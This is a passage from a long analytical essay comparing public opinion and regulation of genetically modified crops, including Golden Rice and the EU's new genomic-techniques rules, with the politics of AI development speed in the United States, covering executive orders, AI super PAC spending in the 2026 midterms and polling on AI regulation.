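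American evidence on conditional opinion is less hopeful. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) surveyed more than 800 adults matched to the population by age, gender and income. Sixty-four percent opposed GM food, and 71 percent of those opponents thought it should be prohibited whatever its risks and benefits. About 45 percent of all respondents were therefore absolute opponents, while 19 percent opposed GM food but might accept it under some conditions. The absolute opponents felt more disgust at the thought of eating GM food, and disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers accounted for people's views about risks and benefits.

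That 45 percent may overstate absolute opposition. People who agree with an absolute statement may not accept its premise, because they can't imagine a GM food with large benefits and no risk. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often retreat from absolute statements on other issues when asked to think of exceptions. In a 2017 reply to Scott's team, Edward Royzman and colleagues argued that fear explained the opposition better than disgust. If they are right, evidence is more likely to change people's minds, since a person can learn that something is safe.

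In *Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues, including Scott, Inbar and Rozin, asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM foods and how well they thought they understood them, then quizzed them on science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed GM foods, the worse they did on the quiz and the better they thought they understood the subject. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for opinions about gene therapy, but not for opinions about climate change.

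A genetics quiz measures only some of the relevant knowledge. Someone might score badly and still know a lot about seed patents or pesticide use, which are common reasons for opposing GM crops. More than 90 percent of respondents opposed GM foods to some degree, so the study had too few enthusiasts to show whether extreme supporters also overrate their knowledge. It also doesn't show that ignorance causes opposition, since people who have firmly decided against something may see little reason to study it.

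Neither continent's policy matched its public opinion very well. GM ingredients were common in American supermarkets even though nearly half of Americans said they wanted a ban regardless of the benefits. Most Europeans would have accepted an apple with a gene from a wild apple, but nobody was selling one. Conditional opinions seem to have lost ground mainly because people had no way to express them in the decisions that mattered, about labels, shelf space and legal categories, and less because few people held them.

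### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a way to help poor children whose diet is mostly rice. In *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, a Project Syndicate column, the political scientist Bjørn Lomborg wrote that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind each year from vitamin A deficiency. He wrote that opponents had delayed the rice by 12 years, during which about eight million children died of the deficiency, and asked whether the opponents weren't partly responsible.

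This is the accelerationists' argument about the harm done by delay, applied to a real product and a count of deaths. But the figure includes every death from the deficiency, whether or not rice could have prevented it, and the rice wasn't ready for most of that time. The 2000 version contained less than 2 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. A version with up to 37 appeared only in 2005, and breeders then had to move the trait into varieties that farmers would want to grow. The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*, by two researchers who study farming in poor countries, reports that Greenpeace denies having kept the rice off the market. Even an approved rice might not have reached the children who needed it, because most families at risk can't grow it themselves, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020).

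Opponents of Golden Rice caused some delay. For example, protesters destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. But nobody can estimate how many deaths that delay caused without knowing how many children would have eaten the rice.

Both sides came to treat Golden Rice as representative of all GM crops. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates urged Greenpeace to stop opposing GM crops, and Golden Rice in particular. Opponents called the rice a Trojan horse, meant to win acceptance for more profitable GM crops. This put pressure on anyone who liked the idea of a vitamin-rich rice from a public institute but distrusted Monsanto's soybeans, because each side had decided that the two had to be accepted or rejected together.

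*Philippines approves commercial use of genetically engineered rice* (The Star, 2021) reported that in August 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. The farmers' network MASIPAG, Greenpeace and others took the government to court the next year. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) revoked the permit. It relied on a defect in the paperwork and on the precautionary principle, which treats a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to protect health and the environment. The safety committee for a field trial in Isabela province had to include a local elected official, but the court found that it had none when the developer applied in 2017. The developer asked to add one on May 28, 2019, eight days after the government had issued the trial permit.

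One committee member had held elected village office in 2017, but the application listed her as president of a women's club. The judges decided that near-compliance wasn't enough when people's health and the environment might be at risk. Someone who thinks Golden Rice is safe will see this as an absurd technicality, but to the petitioners, the developer had left empty the only seat that guaranteed the community a say in the process.

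The judgment also stopped all applications to grow, test or import any GM organism until the government had shown how it would improve its oversight. The petitioners themselves asked the court to change this part. According to the Inquirer's *CA*, they pointed out that the country imports GM corn and soya for animal feed. In August 2024 the court limited the ban to Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, a vegetable with a bacterial gene that protects it from insects. Campaigners who oppose GM crops in general made a case-by-case distinction when a total ban threatened the feed supply.

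The ban could end if the agencies submit proof of safety and legal compliance. The developer, a government institute called PhilRice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported in December that the ban was still in force while the court reviewed the case. Meanwhile, farmers were growing GM corn on 741,000 hectares.

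On April 27, 2026, the government gave PhilRice (2026) a permit to grow a different GM rice, high in iron and zinc. MASIPAG wants that permit suspended too. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) quotes the group's warning that corporations' GM crops will replace traditional seeds, although two nonprofit institutes developed this rice. MASIPAG also argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages, but that argument would apply equally to rice bred without genetic engineering.

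Ordinary buyers may have simpler concerns. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes a survey of 333 Filipino adults, which found that their willingness to eat Golden Rice depended most on reliable information and on whether they expected to find the rice in shops. The sample is small and ISAAA promotes biotech crops, but people have similar concerns about any new food.

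### Europe's second attempt

On June 17, 2026, the EU adopted separate rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques", mainly gene editing and the transfer of genes between plants that can interbreed. The regulation, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Union, 2026), divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding, and the criteria include limits on the number and size of the genetic changes. Authorities check that a plant qualifies and then treat it like any other plant. The rest are in category 2 and still need approval as GM organisms.

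| Plant | EU rules before | New EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutations from radiation or chemicals | Exempt from GM approval | No change |
| Small edit that ordinary breeding could have produced | GM approval | Category 1: a check, then no GM approval |
| Similar edit meant to make the plant tolerate a weedkiller or produce an insecticide | GM approval | Category 2: GM approval |
| Gene from a species it can't breed with, as in Golden Rice | GM approval | No change |

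Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* is only partly right to describe the new rules as a shift toward regulating plants by their final genetics rather than by how breeders made them. The regulation acknowledges that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique, but it puts only the gene-edited ones in category 2. A conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance still doesn't need the approval that category 2 requires. Regulation now depends on method, result and purpose together, which is untidy but closer to how many people seem to judge these plants.

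So a case-by-case view can return after a long two-sided fight. It probably helped that gene editing had a new name and that the rules for older GM crops did not change, so politicians could support the new rules without admitting they had been wrong. Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for New Genomic Techniques regulation* reports that members of the Parliament rejected late amendments that would have reopened the compromise.

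Shoppers haven't yet had a chance to react to the EU's new rules on gene-edited plants. Brunton (2026), in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, explains that the regulation took effect in July 2026, but most of it will apply from 2028, after a two-year implementation period. Seed for category 1 plants must carry a label, but food made from them need not, and Wikifarmer's *EU adopts new genomic technique rules, splitting gene-edited plants into two categories* notes that countries can't opt out of growing them. People who object to gene editing will therefore have trouble avoiding it, much as Europeans did with the mixed soybeans of 1996. If a supermarket chain promises food without gene editing, the old dispute could start again.

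### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017, an obvious tribute to the 1975 meeting there. But Berg's group paused before there was much of an industry, when a public agency paid for most of the work. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, and if they paused, they would lose customers to any rival that kept going. Biologists in 1975 could also see what a safer bacterium would look like, while conditional AI proposals still lack an agreed equivalent.

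AI products are also harder to regulate than crops. A rice variety has a fairly stable set of genes and one main use, so a regulator can grow it for a few seasons and observe the results. An AI model can help a student with homework and a criminal with a cyberattack, and its maker may change it next month. To judge AI case by case, a regulator has to decide whether a "case" is a model, a use or a customer.

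European supermarkets gave up GM ingredients with little difficulty, because ordinary soya was easy to buy and few shoppers missed anything. People who use a chatbot every day would notice if it were gone. If Gaskell and colleagues are right that perceived benefits matter more than perceived risks, the public should be less inclined to reject AI altogether than it was to reject GM food.

The research on knowledge and extremity applies least well to AI. Fernbach and colleagues could compare the public's fears with broad scientific agreement that the GM foods on sale are safe to eat. Scientists have no such agreement about whether people will be able to control a superhuman AI system, and Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, is among those who fear they won't. Anyone who cites the GM study to show that "doomers" don't understand the technology assumes an answer to the question the two camps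 are arguing about.

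## How parties and campaign money took up the division

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in late 2023, neither American party had a settled view of how fast AI should advance. A dispute among technologists becomes a party dispute when politicians find it useful. A president who takes a side gives supporters an elite cue, a signal from a trusted leader about which side is theirs. Donors pay to elect people who agree with them, and AI bills make legislators vote yes or no. If the president's side looks unpopular, the other party campaigns against it. All of this happened in the United States between the 2024 presidential campaign and the congressional elections of November 3, 2026, though the parties never divided as neatly as the camps on X.

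### The build-faster doctrine

Trump campaigned in 2024 on a promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. That July, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced that they would support him. Trump revoked the order when he took office. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the order had contained only two main kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies. Repealing it therefore removed few rules and probably mattered more as a signal that caution about AI was a Democratic position.

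In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That July, Trump called AI "a beautiful baby that's born" and warned against stopping it with "foolish rules". The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* quotes both remarks as examples of the administration's early attitude.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes him as an accelerationist who thinks any federal regulation will hurt American companies and help China win a potentially existential race. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Mondaq, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*). Andreessen had made much the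 same accusation about AI executives in 2023, but Sacks made it as a White House official.

### The fight over state laws

Congress had passed no broad AI law, so states were writing their own. AI companies wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws, because they didn't want to follow fifty sets of rules. In 2025 their allies in Congress added a moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. In the House version, the moratorium would have lasted ten years.

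In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, on an amendment from two Democrats and two Republicans. The senators were less united than the count suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. But the opposition still came from both the left and the right. *AI Factions*, Gage's guide from the Higher Ground Institute, lists Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left alongside Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul on the right.

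Few opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws were arguing about speed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican House member, objected that it took power from the states. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor of the amendment to remove it, wanted to preserve Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians. Someone could also have supported both preemption and strict rules by favoring a strict national law, but the moratorium didn't include one.

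Supporters of preemption tried again in Congress with the annual defense bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump turned to the courts instead, signing an order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

### How Trump came to look like a "decel"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected partners use it. Within a month the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* concluded that accelerationists were losing influence.

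Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 that would let companies voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan. Kahn reports that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called Trump to object, and that Trump postponed the signing while some invited executives were already on their way. Sacks, who no longer worked in the White House, feared that a later administration would make the tests mandatory. That same week, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had asked the president in an open letter to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

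The order that Trump signed on June 2 shortened the 90 days to 30. It also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said Sacks had won the shorter period. CSIS, a Washington think tank, titled its analysis *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

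Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to them. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It couldn't release the model broadly until the administration approved that in July. In August the administration finished its voluntary framework but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system in all but name. The technology site 404 Media ran the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

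The two think tanks disagree mainly because CSIS was writing before the export controls. An accelerationist who supported Trump and then saw the government hold back new models had reason to feel cheated. But the "decel" label is harder to defend, because the export controls applied to a company that the administration had been fighting since February over military contracts, and Trump was still arguing in September that tighter safety rules could help China. Zhou's claim that the debate is about authority fits Trump fairly well, since he wanted AI to advance quickly and also wanted to decide who could release it.

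### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Fairshake raised a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted to regulate crypto, and rewarded friendly ones in both parties.

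Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and one national law. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave $40 million to an associated nonprofit. Sledge notes that Anthropic did not allow its money to be spent on elections. Each network has one group for Democrats and one for Republicans, so neither set out to make AI a party issue.

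AI groups had spent $72.3 million for or against candidates by November 6, according to the post-election edition of *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Industry groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million across 68 seats, based on a different tracker that probably counts a different set of groups.

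The industry's side spent less even though it had raised far more. In July, safety groups were still far behind in fundraising, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But much of the industry's money never went to a congressional race, and Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million in the bank.

Nearly half of the pro-regulation spending went to one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Groups supporting him spent $21.3 million, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35. The result was poor for Public First but not much of a victory for the industry, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher also had about $10 million in support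 from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who did not cite AI as a reason.

After the primaries, the super PACs mostly stayed away from close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and campaign finance observers attributed this to AI's unpopularity. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes another reason to prefer safe seats, which is that giving fairly small amounts to near-certain winners earns loyalty and improves a group's record. For example, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober's primary in Texas, one of several that were never close, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

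*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two big networks also rarely mentioned AI in their advertisements. Politicians could learn from the spending which positions on AI were risky, but voters who saw the ads would have learned little about the dispute. Two newer groups did attack candidates over AI itself: Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers and teachers' unions fund, and Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group.

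### Who won, and why the money's effect is hard to see

The table gives the general-election results that Gage had collected by November 6, when a few races were still undecided.

| Group | Position | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida), and candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), all Republicans |
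| Public First, Democratic arm | Supported | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None listed |
| Public First, Republican arm | Supported | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed | None | Six Republicans, including Jon Husted (Ohio Senate) and Roger Marshall (Kansas Senate) |
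| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed | None | Husted, Flint, Buckhout and Jay Feely (Arizona), all Republicans, and Jimmy Gomez (Democrat, California) |

Sources disagree about some of these races. The industry's spending on Graham comes to $3.2 million in federal filings and $4.8 million in press reports. Gage counts three competitive losses for Leading the Future, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina.

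In 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) notes that their Senate victory in Kansas was the party's first there since 1932. A candidate's party therefore explains most of the results in the table. Public First supported Democrats and Republicans for the same reason, yet all four of the Democrats listed won and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, an industry-backed Democrat beat a Republican whom the safety network supported.

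The populist groups' targets lost in all eleven attempts, but that record is less impressive for the same reason. Both groups count Husted, so the eleven attempts involved only ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Gomez, a Democratic incumbent whose loss a Democratic wave can't easily explain, but a single race has too many other possible causes to prove that the ads worked.

Researchers could compare candidates a group attacked with similar candidates it ignored. Suppose the attacked Republicans did nine points worse than in the previous election and the others did eight points worse. The ads might explain the extra point, or they might explain none of it, because a group that wants a good record picks opponents who already seem weak. In Ohio, researchers would also have to account for the more than $64 million that crypto groups spent to help Husted.

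Polls don't settle how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite a pre-election poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent named either as their most important issue. They think AI mattered mainly as part of larger worries about jobs, corruption and electricity bills.

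Local ballot measures are clearer evidence because voters were deciding directly about data centers, and the industry lost 40 of 41. But those voters were judging buildings near their homes, not the speed of frontier models, and news coverage could easily blur the difference. A summary line in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) contrasts anger over data centers with the failures of "pro-acceleration groups", as if the vote had been about acceleration.

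### Six factions and two labels

The Higher Ground Institute's guide divides AI politics into six factions. Gage takes the spending figures from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI and politics. The tracker sorts the money into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety".

| Faction | Main concern or role | Tracker's label for its 2026 money |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI brings abundance, and regulation protects big companies and helps China | Pro-innovation |
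| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so frontier companies need binding rules | Pro-safety |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology | Pro-safety |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination | No super PAC money |
| MAGA Populists | Child safety, Big Tech's power and data centers | No super PAC money |
| Pragmatists | Work on the text of bills | No super PAC money |

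Gage objects that the tracker's two labels hide who is paying and why, though they are a sensible way to add up spending, since each advertisement helps or hurts a particular candidate. The tracker gives the same label to Guardrails Alliance, which says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and Public First, which runs largely on AI money. White's tally instead counts Public First's spending with that of the rest of the AI and crypto industries, so when one of the network's Republicans lost in Alabama, White listed the race as an industry defeat. White points out, though, that other AI companies probably didn't see Rutinel's victory in Colorado as theirs.

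The word "safety" causes similar trouble. Gage writes that it means reducing extinction risk to the AI Safety faction, preventing discrimination to AI Ethics and protecting children to MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture. A candidate who promises "AI safety" could satisfy three factions that want different laws.

### Both parties are divided

Republican politicians have to choose between Trump's support for the industry and voters who distrust it. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis has argued loudly for state regulation, and the state's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Hashim and colleagues mention that a Trump-backed super PAC even attacked Democrats for their links to data centers.

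Democrats have moved toward criticizing the industry. In September, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) still described both parties as afraid to confront it. But Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against tech companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted, said in his victory speech, "I do not work for data centers." *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) includes this among several such remarks.

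Posts about technology by 21 of the party's possible presidential candidates nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). The count includes posts on subjects such as phone bans in schools, and a nonprofit that wants tech regulation commissioned it, so it isn't a precise measure of opposition to AI.

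Construction unions, which usually support Democrats, want the jobs that data centers bring. Some AI Populists want to halt data center construction to gain bargaining power over the industry, while others think AI regulation shouldn't be tied to that fight. Some Democrats also accepted help from the industry's side, as in Moskowitz's race. For now, Democrats agree more about who has too much power over AI than about how quickly it should develop.

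### Does taking a party's side backfire?

People who want stronger AI rules disagree about whether to work through one party. Public First assumes that the cause needs support from both. The worry is that Republicans who come to see AI safety as a Democratic project will oppose it even when they would otherwise agree.

Some evidence supports this worry. The campaign against preemption won because Republicans joined it. Even if Democrats end up with 56 senators, as Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, they will need Trump's signature and four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. The industry's allies have also begun to appeal to party loyalty. White describes a Kansas ad that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit".

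Climate change is the obvious precedent for parties taking sides on AI speed. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich appeared with the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi in an ad calling for action on the climate. By 2011 he was running for president and called the ad probably the dumbest thing he had done in recent years. It's hard to say how much Democratic advocacy contributed to his change of mind, because companies and think tanks had been funding a campaign against climate science for two decades.

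*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a short LessWrong post, makes the case for partisan pressure. It argues that when a politician adopts an already popular position, the politician looks better and the position doesn't look worse. Trump backed down on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. Republican attacks on Biden's handling of the border didn't make him want looser controls. When Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record license plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed.

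These examples show that partisan criticism doesn't always backfire, but garrison chose them to make that point, and Trump was under other pressures too. He paused many of his tariffs in April 2025 after financial markets fell sharply, so investors and Democrats were pushing in the same direction, which they would not be on a pause in AI development. garrison accepts that it would be very hard to get Trump to do anything he expects to hurt the stock market, and also favors funding outreach to the right, so the disagreement with Public First is smaller than it first appears.

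The midterms have made the cross-party approach harder because most of the Republicans Public First supported won't be in Congress. But Hashim expects the defeat to help by making the remaining Republicans more willing to defy Trump. If partisan pressure works as garrison believes, some of them should start supporting AI rules they used to avoid. If it backfires, the damage should appear first among Republican voters, most of whom told pollsters in May that they wanted the government to test AI models before release.

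## Whether voters have polarized over AI speed

The argument about partisan pressure depends on what Republican voters think, and polls from the weeks before the midterms give some idea of that. From September 24 to 28, 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view, as did 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent of adults thought AI was developing too slowly.

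Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27 percent said the pace was about right. Few Americans want AI to go faster, so voters mostly divide between "too fast" and "about right", a narrower disagreement than the one between accelerationists and people who want a pause.

The 22-point gap between the parties is too large to be a sampling accident, but it accounts for little of the disagreement over whether AI is developing too fast. A randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican would give different answers about 48 percent of the time (0.76 × 0.46 + 0.24 × 0.54). With no gap, and 65 percent of each party saying "too fast", they would still disagree 45.5 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement is therefore within the parties, especially the Republican Party, which is split almost in half.

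The gap matters more to politicians, because a Democrat who calls for slower development can expect about three-quarters of the party's voters to share the worry behind it, while a Republican can expect only a little over half to do so.

Neither party has won much trust on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither.

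### Slowing down if China doesn't

Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in the same month. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48 percent agreed AI was already advanced enough to justify an outright pause. The figure was 58 percent among 2024 Harris voters and 44 percent among Trump voters. Since 40 percent of Trump voters wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits, a pause was slightly ahead even in that group.

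Harris and Trump voters were closer on the danger itself. Among Harris voters, 70 percent saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters.

Opinion was more divided when pollsters mentioned that slowing down might mean falling behind other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents were split on whether this would be acceptable, and that many, particularly Trump voters, wanted to keep America's lead. In June, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. That gap is about as wide as the gap on pace and may partly explain it. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still not want their own country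 to slow down alone.

Voters seem more willing to risk China taking the lead for the sake of rules than for a slowdown. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them.

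### Is the gap growing?

One AP-NORC poll can't show a trend, so the best evidence comes from other questions that pollsters have repeated. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) follows a Pew question about whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned than excited. Tech Brew (2025) gives the approximate partisan gap for 2021. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tracks confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys taken four months apart, and 1,241 people answered both.

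| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 31% | about 45% | Republicans about 15 higher | Tech Brew |
| | 2023 | 46% | 59% | Republicans 13 higher | Anderson and Bishop |
| | 2025 | 51% | 50% | Democrats 1 higher | Anderson and Bishop |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 54% | 70% | Republicans 16 higher | Gottfried and colleagues |
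| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | Democrats 13 higher | Gottfried and colleagues |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 77% | 53% | Democrats 24 higher | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | Democrats 22 higher | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose new data centers nearby | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 57% | 39% | Democrats 18 higher | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
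| | June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | Democrats 15 higher | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the two parties were equally worried, either because they had come to agree or because Democrats were growing more worried and Republicans less. The second explanation now looks more likely. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 43 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm society, and Annenberg's summer survey also found Democrats somewhat more pessimistic.

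The gap seems to have reversed, but little evidence suggests that it grew during 2026. Annenberg's gaps narrowed by two or three points, which is too little to mean much. Opposition to data centers rose sharply in both parties over those four months, so opinion can change a lot without polarizing.

Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI after Trump replaced Biden, and Republicans gained some, probably because of the change in president. A gap over AI companies is harder to explain that way. In 2024, the parties had about equally little confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked that confidence. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations. Democrats may be reacting to the alliance between technology executives and Trump.

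Party gaps on AI can also shrink quickly. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local elected officials before and after the release of ChatGPT for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Support for regulating AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, which cut the gap from 32 points to 16. Party affected the officials' views on policy more than it affected their expectations of what AI would do.

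Age may be a more important division than party. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less favorable toward AI after two years of improving attitudes, especially young adults.

### How wording changes the answer

Small changes in a survey's answer options can make the public look more or less divided. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose. Another 2 percent said "too slowly" and 19 percent "about the right pace", compared with 8 and 27 percent in AP-NORC's survey. The surveys were seven months apart, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, but some of AP-NORC's respondents had probably never thought about the question.

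How divided voters look over which party to trust on AI also seems to depend on the answers a poll offers. Fox News (2026) reported in April that voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI by 51 to 46 percent, with almost nobody giving another answer. When AP-NORC let people say "neither", that was the most common answer.

The clearest evidence on conditions comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters and offered each several pairs of policies. The options were no regulation, mandatory safety standards, and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

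| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% | 20% |
| Standards or no regulation | Standards 78%, no regulation 8% | 14% |
| Standards or ban | Standards 66%, ban 21% | 13% |

Nearly two-thirds of voters chose to stop more powerful AI in the first question, but most of them evidently wanted some kind of control, and stopping was the only kind that question offered. Support for a ban on local data centers also fell, from 57 to 38 percent, when the alternative was a data center with AI guardrails instead of one without AI-specific rules.

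People may also support two policies that seem to conflict. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the pause letter, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. Those shares add up to well over 100 percent, so at least a third of adults must have supported both.

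The party gap also narrows when poll questions include conditions. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead.

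| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Pause AI development now | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | Landymore |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | Gallup |
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
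| Limited regulation is riskier than strict rules that might help China | 42% | 48% | Napolitan News Service |

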